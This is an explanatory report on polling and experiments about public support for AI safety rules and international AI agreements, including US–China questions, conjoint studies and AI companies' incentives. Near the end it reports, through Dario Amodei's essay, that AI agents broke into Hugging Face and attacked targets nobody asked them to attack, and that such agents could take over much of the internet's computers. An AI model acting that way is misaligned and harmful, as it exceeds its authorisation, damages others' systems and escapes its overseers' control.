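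Whether the government should make rules for AI companies, whether the United States should sign an agreement with other countries, and whether it should hold back if China might not are separate questions, but people can easily cite a poll on one as evidence about another. Support is very high for safety rules at home and much lower for holding back while a rival may not. Support for an agreement with China would fall somewhere in between, and pollsters have asked about it least.

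### Concern about AI and rules at home

Many Americans now worry that AI could cause human extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, 63 per cent of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). That total includes 26 per cent who chose "moderate" and 37 per cent who thought the risk was significant or the outcome almost certain.

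People worry about other AI risks at least as much as losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would address one of several fears, and might do little for a truck driver who expects to lose his job to existing technology.

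Support for rules is even higher than concern. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. In a May 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Both questions present slower development as a drawback, but people who already think AI is moving too fast are unlikely to see it as one.

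Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours a more cautious path for AI, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore both cite accurate figures from the same poll.

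In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. The figure may overstate support for what sounds close to a ban, because respondents did not have to choose it over anything else and people tend to agree with pollsters' statements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, found in a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. That figure combines people who would accept a delay with people who want a permanent ban.

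None of these results shows majority support for anything as strict as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would ban even training runs the size of GPT-4's. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's question would not have applied to systems as powerful as today's.

### Agreements with other countries

The AI Policy Institute also asked about coordinating with allies on AI standards, which 55 per cent supported and 26 per cent opposed. Mandatory safety testing before release, also put as a single proposal, had 71 per cent support and 13 per cent opposition. Opposition was therefore twice as high for the international measure, even though the partners were allies.

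Only 49 per cent of Republicans supported coordination with allies, but the AI Policy Institute left this result out of a chart of Republican opinion titled "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". Anyone who relied on the chart would overestimate how easily an international agreement could win Republican votes.

An agreement among allies would leave out China, so these figures are of limited use for predicting how voters would judge a deal with Beijing. In August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked a more relevant question, about a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which majorities in both parties supported. Unusually, respondents in its surveys read a briefing and the main arguments for and against a proposal before they decide. Still, a ban on one kind of weapon would not require AI companies to give up their next model, and Americans have been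 familiar with weapons treaties for decades.

In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, half of respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to impose strict safety limits and testing, so that no country could build a powerful AI system, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Another 23 per cent preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The question describes American enforcement, so a respondent could want the United States to restrain other countries but not to accept foreign inspectors itself.

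A better test would be to ask voters whether the United States and China should both stop training more powerful systems, with inspections in each country. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Donald Trump to consider a mutual pause, but little polling on the idea had been published. Voters might prefer a mutual pause to one by the United States alone, because it removes the fear of falling behind, but they might like it less than a domestic rule, because they would have to believe that China was complying. Experiments that vary the terms of an imagined agreement offer some evidence on this, though they are not opinion polls.

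### Slowing down when China may not

In Politico's September poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but fewer, 48 per cent, favoured "pausing development of more advanced AI models", while 31 per cent favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a passage saying that respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". The passage gives no percentages, so it may describe the same 48 to 31 result or a separate question.

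| 2024 vote | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Pause development | Continue development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 61% | 44% | 40% |
| Harris | 72% | 58% | 28% |
| All respondents | 63% | 48% | 31% |

These figures come from Blaze Media, with the three levels of risk added together. Among both Trump's and Harris's voters, far fewer people wanted a pause than saw the risk. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided on what to do, while Harris's voters favoured a pause by two to one. This is a problem for a treaty, because even a united Democratic caucus in the new Senate would need 11 Republican votes.

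A person can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still want to keep developing it. If China would build the same system anyway, with less care, a pause by the United States would give up its influence over the technology without removing the danger. Other people may value staying ahead more than avoiding the risk, or doubt that a moderate risk justifies stopping. The poll does not separate these reasons, and only the first would disappear if China agreed to stop too.

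CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar tension from a poll taken the same week. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both could happen only if China also slowed down. An agreement that bound both countries equally might satisfy those who meant that the United States should stay ahead, if they think it is ahead now.

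Many Americans do not think the United States leads in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 per cent said China was more advanced, 12 per cent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Most public rankings put American models in front, but a voter who believes that China leads could see an equal limit on both countries as locking in a Chinese advantage. The same voter might instead welcome the agreement as a restraint on China, so it is hard to say how this belief would affect support.

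Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Among all adults, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important, and the share was higher among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (34 per cent). The difference by age was larger, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so voters probably care more about leading in AI than adults as a whole do.

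Mentioning China does not always reduce support for caution. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The AP-NORC poll found that slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, well below the share who said the same about human control. However, Fox News' respondents could choose caution without accepting that China would get ahead, and AP-NORC's rated each goal separately, so they did not have to give one up for another. The most likely explanation is that support falls when people have to accept that a rival may overtake them, but this rests on a comparison across separate polls. A firmer test would ask everyone the same question and add "even if China does not" for a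 random half.

### Opinion outside the United States

A YouGov poll of British adults in January 2025, commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, found that 60 per cent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The most advanced models mostly come from other countries, so British voters would give up less under such a ban than Americans would. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About three-quarters wanted international laws on AI, but respondents were not asked about a particular rival or limit.

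Chinese respondents tend to be far more positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of them thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. This suggests less popular demand for limits in China, although online surveys there reach educated city-dwellers more easily than the rural poor.

Fear of the authorities can also distort answers. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues tested this with list experiments, which let people express a sensitive view without admitting to it. Each person sees several statements and says only how many are true for them. Half also see a sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party, but estimated support in the list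 experiments was between 50 and 70 per cent.

People in China can probably say what they think of a chatbot without much fear. A question about whether Xi Jinping should let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much more sensitive. Surveys in China can therefore show how people feel about AI, but they are a poor guide to how people would judge an agreement the leadership had already accepted or rejected.

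### Wording, samples and sponsors

The main American polls differ in whom they asked and who ran them.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | News agency and university research centre |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Broadcaster, with the polling firm YouGov |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | News outlet, with the research firm Public First |
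| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Non-partisan research centre |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Non-profit that favours more caution |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Broadcaster, with a Democratic and a Republican firm |

A poll's sponsor can get a welcome result through the wording of a question, without falsifying anything. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach", which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible". Three-quarters of voters in each party chose the careful approach. The question attached a security benefit to caution and made speed sound reckless. An industry group could just as easily have asked people to choose between "leading the world in medical breakthroughs"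 and "letting China set the rules".

The institute's 2026 survey also measured how much support for a ban on local data centres depends on the alternative. Its pollsters described the ban in identical words in two questions but changed the alternative. Fifty-seven per cent chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative included safety standards and protections for workers.

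Poll results also depend on who is sampled. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. The institute asked whether people were more excited or more concerned, while AP-NORC asked about speed. The institute also recruited from panels that people choose to join, which researchers have found especially unreliable for young adults, while NORC recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses. Without more polls, it is unclear whether one generation would be more supportive of an agreement.

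### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

Before the midterm elections, AI mattered less to voters than most other issues when they chose whom to support. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84 per cent. Among Democratic voters, 54 per cent called AI very important, compared with 34 per cent of Republican voters.

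The economy also led Gallup's October survey, with healthcare and the war in Iran near the top (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). AI and data centres came 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026). AI came last of 13 issues even in a poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Half of the voters in the same poll thought AI was moving too fast, though.

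Polls around election day seem to conflict. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1 per cent of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC News exit poll, however, 23 per cent said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

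The question format explains much of the gap, since a voter can call ten issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The subject also changed, and many people who never think about frontier models have a view on a large data center that may raise their electricity bill.

Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Mills counts 27 approved measures that restricted or opposed data centres and 13 rejected proposals that would have helped developers. Of the restrictive measures that passed, 21 were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute, so the results are less nationally representative than they appear.

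It is harder to tell whether the issue changed who won seats in Congress. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) polled 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25. The link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that on election day most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

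Interest groups have interpreted the result differently. The environmental group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage with battleground voters on data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Cygnal, which works for the party that lost, stressed how few people based their vote on AI. Both findings can be right, because a party can be far ahead on an issue that decides few votes.

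Opponents of data centres also might not support a treaty. In the August survey, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment in explaining their view, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Limits on training might reduce demand for data centres, which could lead some opponents to support an agreement. Others would be satisfied if the developer built somewhere else.

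### Why large majorities may not decide a ratification vote

If few people choose candidates based on AI policy, a senator can oppose a popular agreement without losing many votes. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. In April 2013, a bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed. Far fewer people opposed the bill, but they were more likely to punish a senator over it. When few people vote based on AI policy, a senator also has some freedom to support an unpopular agreement, but companies with a lot to lose will pay attention to the senator's vote either way.

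Neither party has much public trust on AI to help it sell an agreement. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance on the issue. A CBS News (2026) poll in May found that two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. People who want strict limits may still reject an agreement if they expect Washington to enforce it badly, and they may have doubts about Beijing as well.

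Most polls also record opinions before any organised campaign against the proposal. The AI Policy Institute attached an objection to many of its policy options, but a one-sentence objection written by a sympathetic sponsor is a mild test. In a ratification fight, voters would hear for months that China was cheating or that the treaty would eliminate jobs, often from politicians they trust. Support can fall a long way during such a campaign. In 2022, polls showed that clear majorities of Australians favoured an Indigenous advisory body to parliament, known as the Voice. After a long campaign in which the main opposition party urged a No vote, only 40 per cent voted for it in October 2023.

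Public opinion can also come to constrain politicians more. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Democrats united against data centres only about a year before the midterms, and by election day some prominent Republicans had changed sides. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". He later announced a halt to new data centre permits but still lost his seat.

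## Which terms make the public support or reject an AI agreement?

Most polls ask people to judge an agreement as a whole. If 55 per cent of voters support it, the result doesn't show whether they like the safety tests, the list of members or the promise of inspections. Knowing this would help negotiators identify terms they can trade away because few people care about them, and avoid terms so unpopular that they could make the agreement fail.

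Political scientists use conjoint experiments to measure how much each term of a proposal affects support. They ask people to choose between invented proposals whose terms vary at random. Two teams have run large experiments like this on AI rules, and found that people care a lot about whether the rules protect their safety and much less about whether the rules are national or international. Neither team asked about a limit on training frontier models.

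### How a conjoint experiment works

Suppose researchers want to test two features of an agreement. One is who inspects the data centres, either international inspectors or each country's own. The other is how many countries join, either 40 or 160. A computer builds pairs of proposals by drawing these options at random, and respondents pick the proposal they prefer from each pair. Here are four invented choices:

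| Pair | Proposal A | Proposal B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | International inspectors, 160 countries | National inspectors, 40 countries | A |
| 2 | National inspectors, 160 countries | International inspectors, 40 countries | B |
| 3 | International inspectors, 40 countries | International inspectors, 160 countries | B |
| 4 | National inspectors, 40 countries | National inspectors, 160 countries | A |

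Four of the eight proposals (1A, 2B and both in pair 3) have international inspectors. Respondents chose three of those four, so the marginal mean is 75 per cent for international inspectors and 25 per cent for national inspectors. The marginal means for 40 and 160 countries are both 50 per cent, so the number of countries made no difference.

In symbols, the marginal mean of an option *l* is E[Y | X = *l*], where Y is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not, and X is the option the proposal contained. It averages over the proposal's other features. The computer assigned the features at random, so with thousands of choices instead of four, proposals with international inspectors would be like the others in every other respect. The gap between the two marginal means, here 50 percentage points, would then be the effect of the inspectors alone.

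This gap understates how well an option does in a direct contest. In pairs 1 and 2, where the proposals had different inspectors, the one with international inspectors won both times. Both proposals in pair 3 had international inspectors, so one had to win and the other lose, which pulled the marginal mean for international inspectors down towards 50 per cent.

A marginal mean also mixes how many people prefer an option with how much they care about it, as the political scientist Scott Abramson and colleagues showed in a 2022 critique of the method. Suppose 60 out of 100 people mildly prefer national rules but care more about safety, while the other 40 always choose international rules. Each person compares a national proposal with an international one. Half the time the two proposals match on safety, and the 60 choose the national one. Otherwise they choose the safer proposal, which is the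 national one half the time. The national proposal therefore gets an average of 45 votes from this group. The international proposal gets the other 15 and all 40 from the second group, so it wins by 55 to 45, although most people prefer national rules.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two agreements, but legislators in a ratification vote choose between one agreement and none. Researchers therefore often also ask respondents to rate each proposal separately.

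### Safety matters more than who makes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposed AI rules, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short account of AI's benefits and risks in each field. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

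The table gives the gap between the two marginal means for each feature, in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the other option, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance (not significant at the 5 per cent level).

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 | −2.6 |
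| China | 1.3* | −4.0 | 10.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| India | 3.0* | 5.4 | 1.6* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 | −3.0* |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4* | 2.8 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Across all seven countries, the preference for safety is about four times as large as the preference for international rules. The two proposals matched on any one feature in about 43 per cent of pairs. Allowing for that, safety beat innovation in roughly 61 per cent of direct contests, while international rules beat national ones in only about 53 per cent. Even the order on the screen had a bigger effect than the level of the rules. Respondents chose the proposal listed first 56 per cent of the time, a gap of 12 points over the one listed second. (This does not bias the results, because each option was equally likely to be listed first.)

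People in the two countries that matter most for frontier AI were the least keen on international rules. The average American preference was close to zero, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of national rules to 2 points in favour of international ones. That average could still hide a split between Americans who want international rules and those who do not. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made little difference to people's choices, but they measured it with questions about incomes, public ownership and welfare, which might not pick up a disagreement between Republicans and Democrats over China.

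Respondents who agreed that their country should work with others "even if this reduces" its sovereignty preferred international rules. Those who disagreed had, on average, almost no preference either way.

Chinese respondents preferred national rules by 4 points. People in China may give pollsters the answers they think officials want, but which answer that would be here is unclear, because the Chinese government promotes global AI governance.

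Chinese respondents only slightly preferred national rules to international ones, and other features could outweigh that preference. Based on the published estimates, people would choose a proposal that combines safety, government control and international rules about 60 per cent of the time in the United States and 54 per cent in China. A safety agreement between governments would therefore do better than the average proposal in both countries.

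None of these features seems to affect the ratings very much. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), the least popular combination would score about 4.5 and the most popular about 4.8. Most people seem to mildly support almost any regulation of AI. A government could therefore concede a good deal in negotiations without losing many supporters, but better terms probably wouldn't produce enthusiasm.

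The preference for international rules was larger for warfare (5.0 points) than for the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6). Lundgren and Tallberg think this is because military AI most obviously causes harm across borders. Dangerous frontier models would also cause harm across borders, so people might treat a limit on training them more like a rule on weapons than one on office software. But respondents never saw a proposal that stopped a company from building something or named the other countries involved. Chinese respondents also strongly preferred national rules for warfare.

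In an exploratory comparison in the same study, respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job also preferred safety, but by 8.5 points less than respondents with none of these advantages. Most legislators who would vote on a treaty belong to the first group. If they share its views, they may be less attracted to a safety agreement than their voters are.

### Many members and the United Nations

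The experiment in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, covers more of the terms that diplomats would argue about. The polling firm Respondi surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The proposals varied in four ways:

- 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries took part.
- The United Nations, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together led the drafting.
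- Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
- The agreement dealt with user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general.

Broad membership had the strongest effect. Respondents in every country preferred the UN as the drafter, and some of the enforcement mechanisms had strong support. These are early results from slides that invite other researchers' comments, so the sizes of the effects may change.

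A preference for many members could reduce support for a deal between only the United States and China, but the smallest agreement in the experiment had 40 members, so it didn't test a two-country deal. People may prefer large memberships because they expect larger agreements to work better. On AI, however, an agreement between the United States and China could cover more of the world's AI development than one among 160 other countries. Researchers could test whether people care about the number of members or about how much the agreement covers by telling respondents what share of the world's advanced chips each agreement includes.

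The preference for the UN fits with the low public trust in either great power to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53 per cent of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Governments elsewhere might therefore find it easier to win voters' support for a text drafted by the UN, even if American and Chinese officials had settled the substance beforehand.

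When Gallego and colleagues asked about concerns, respondents most often mentioned weapons and job losses, but in the conjoint they gave more support to agreements on user data. The only explanation in the slides is a suggestion that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy. If so, evidence that superintelligence is dangerous would not be enough to win support for a treaty on it, because voters would also have to believe that a treaty could stop it.

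Researchers have run this kind of experiment on climate agreements for longer, with similar results on membership and enforcement. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports an experimental survey in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support was higher for agreements that included more countries and imposed a small sanction on those that missed their targets. People also preferred agreements that cost less and divided the costs according to familiar principles of fairness. Voters may be more willing to pay if other countries pay too, because the policy is then more likely to work and seems fairer.

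In the United States, better terms raised support for a climate agreement from 29 to 47 per cent, a large increase that still fell short of a majority. Whether better terms can save an unpopular treaty depends on how much support it starts with, according to HuffPost's *How Can Countries Make Progress on Global Climate Policy?*. AI regulation in general starts with much more support than climate agreements did. A cap on training might not, because it would cost more, and few pollsters have asked about it.

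Neither AI experiment varied how the costs were shared, although this could be among the hardest terms to settle. A cap on compute would cost the United States and China far more than countries with no frontier companies. Americans might consider an equal cap fair because it would hold both countries to the same limit, or unfair because their own companies would lose more.

### Whom people trust to run it

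Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, asked parallel questions in the United States and China about who could be trusted with AI. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival country's least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. A joint US–China inspectorate would therefore combine the government each public trusts most with the one it trusts least. Inspectors from other countries would start out less trusted than a person's own government but more trusted than the rival's.

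Li also found that people who thought AI benefits society, and who supported international cooperation, had more trust in a wide range of institutions, including the rival's government. This could be a problem for campaigns for strict limits, whose most natural supporters think AI is dangerous and, if this pattern holds, may be less likely to trust the other side to comply. But a person can want an agreement with a government because they don't trust it. Inspections are meant for such cases, and Li's survey didn't measure support for an agreement with inspections.

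Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", according to Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). Of those who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

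The combined figure does not show a majority for international control, because a public-private partnership can be entirely American. Managing and operating an AI system is also different from checking that other people obey a limit. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those respondents may have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved their trust. In a treaty debate, people who distrust every institution would probably be harder to win over than people without an opinion, who could move either way.

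In the same survey, 78 per cent of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 out of 10 or higher. With other answers held constant, each extra point on this rating was associated with about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with about 14 per cent higher odds of choosing the US government, but had no clear association with choosing a multinational partnership.

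That worry is common. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of the same respondents rated their concern at 6 or higher, and people who knew AI well were about as worried as people who did not. RAND concludes that the concern comes from rivalry with China in general. If so, a crisis over Taiwan or trade could weaken support for an AI agreement even if nothing about AI had changed.

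### Support when the terms have a price

Lundgren and Tallberg did not specify in their proposals what anyone would lose, so respondents could choose safety without considering the loss of a job, a product or a share of a pension fund invested in AI companies. Real agreements involve losses, and opponents will make sure voters hear about them.

Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people in January and February 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Some of its questions included trade-offs. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that when the question mentioned no drawbacks, 83 per cent supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. When respondents had to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control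 of its own path, only 49 per cent chose coordination, while 41 per cent chose national control. Republicans were the only group that preferred national control.

Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 per cent when respondents were told that the United States would have to cede control. Other drawbacks had much less effect. Eighty-six per cent still considered verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87 per cent said the same of holding companies accountable even if that exposed them to lawsuits. Respondents seem to have felt the country's loss of control as their own, while the other drawbacks fell mainly on companies.

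An experiment on national AI regulation suggests that costs matter more to the public than Fathom's high figures imply. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo presented people in six countries with arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government rules. In most policy areas, the arguments about costs reduced support the most. The format of Fathom's questions may explain the difference. Its respondents had already rated the same principles without the costs, and people tend to stay consistent with what they have just said. Fathom also raised the costs in a short "even if" clause, which is weaker than an argument that regulation will do damage.

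Gallego and colleagues found that people like enforcement, which seems to conflict with Fathom's finding that Americans dislike giving up control. Many people probably picture enforcement applying to other countries, but if inspectors could enter a data centre in Shenzhen, they would also have to be able to enter one in Texas. Supporters would call this a way to catch China cheating, and opponents would call it foreign control of American technology. Both descriptions would be accurate, so public support may depend on which one people hear more often.

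### When politicians take sides

Respondents in a conjoint experiment judge proposals without seeing anyone endorse or criticise them. Most voters would learn about a real agreement from politicians and campaigners, and would judge it partly by who supported it. Political scientists call such signals from trusted politicians or groups elite cues. To measure their effect, researchers show everyone the same policy but randomly vary who endorses or criticises it.

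In an experiment published by Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg in 2021, almost 10,000 people in three countries read praise or criticism of one of five international organisations and then said how much confidence they had in it. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did, and messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves. An international AI agency that came under attack during a ratification debate would therefore probably be poor at defending itself. It would need governments and campaign groups to defend it, and they would have to work harder than its critics.

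Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders found in a 2017 study that the effect of cues depends on how far the public has already divided by party. People mostly follow their own side on a polarised issue, but a message from any party can persuade them if the parties have not yet taken sides. Concern about AI is still fairly bipartisan, which suggests that the first well-known politicians to campaign for or against an agreement could have unusual influence. Persuading both sides may soon become harder on the question of national control, where Fathom already found Republicans moving away from everyone else.

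Voters take cues from their peers as well as from politicians. Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff found in 2017 that the views of ordinary people like themselves could shift respondents' opinions on foreign policy, even without cues from political leaders. A party leader may therefore find it harder to turn voters against an AI treaty if their friends are all worried about AI.

Arguments against an agreement may reduce public support less than attacks from trusted politicians do. In the University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons, 74 per cent of respondents still supported a treaty ban enforced by an international agency after reading the case against it. Support was almost the same across parties, but no party leader had told respondents which side to take.

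A long partisan campaign could also change what the terms mean. In a survey taken before such a campaign, "international" is a fairly neutral description of where rules apply. If one party spent a year attacking international inspectors, its supporters might start to read the word as a sign that the proposal was the other party's. The marginal means from 2025 would then be a poor guide to their choices.

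## How do AI companies respond to international rules?

AI companies could supply the money and arguments that a campaign against an international AI agreement would need. The leading companies have publicly supported some international cooperation, such as common safety tests and incident reports, but none has backed a ban on training larger models. Most of their documented lobbying concerns state and national laws, and there is much less evidence about how they would respond to a treaty.

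### What a company stands to lose

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to those that continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Each cell in this invented example gives the expected profits of company A and then company B, in billions of dollars, after allowing for the chance of a disaster.

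| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Company A earns more by continuing whether company B slows down (8 instead of 6) or continues (4 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and earn 4 each, instead of the 6 each they would earn if both slowed down. Both therefore have a reason to support a rule that binds them both, but A would fight a rule that binds only A, because it would leave A with 1.

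Real companies are not equal, though. If A were so far ahead that it expected 7 from an unrestrained race, it would lose by accepting a rule that gave it 6. The type of limit also matters. If all new training stopped, the leader would keep its advantage for as long as it could sell its existing models. A cap at the level of the leader's best model would let the others catch up. A leader might therefore prefer a halt to training, while a company in fourth place might prefer a cap.

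Sales to China matter most to chip makers. Nvidia earned about 13 per cent of its revenue there in the year to January 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in the country. American limits on trade with China therefore close a large market to Nvidia but have little effect on the other two. An agreement that relaxed chip controls in return for limits on AI training could reopen that market, but it could also reduce demand for chips elsewhere.

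Companies that publish their models have different worries about treaties from companies that keep their models private. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Its developer can't see what users do with it or withdraw it after an incident. A treaty that required developers to monitor use, or to be able to shut a model down, would be an expense for a company with a closed model but could end open releases.

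### From the employees' letter to the Security Council

The push for a slowdown in 2026 began with staff. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures on their statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found a rival company. A signatory could support having the ability to slow development and still oppose using it.

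OpenAI as a company endorsed the idea of pacing AI. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said the world would need to do this "at some point in the future" and offered to help the US government develop the means.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September that the time had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps:

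1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this would need government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may break the law.
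3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

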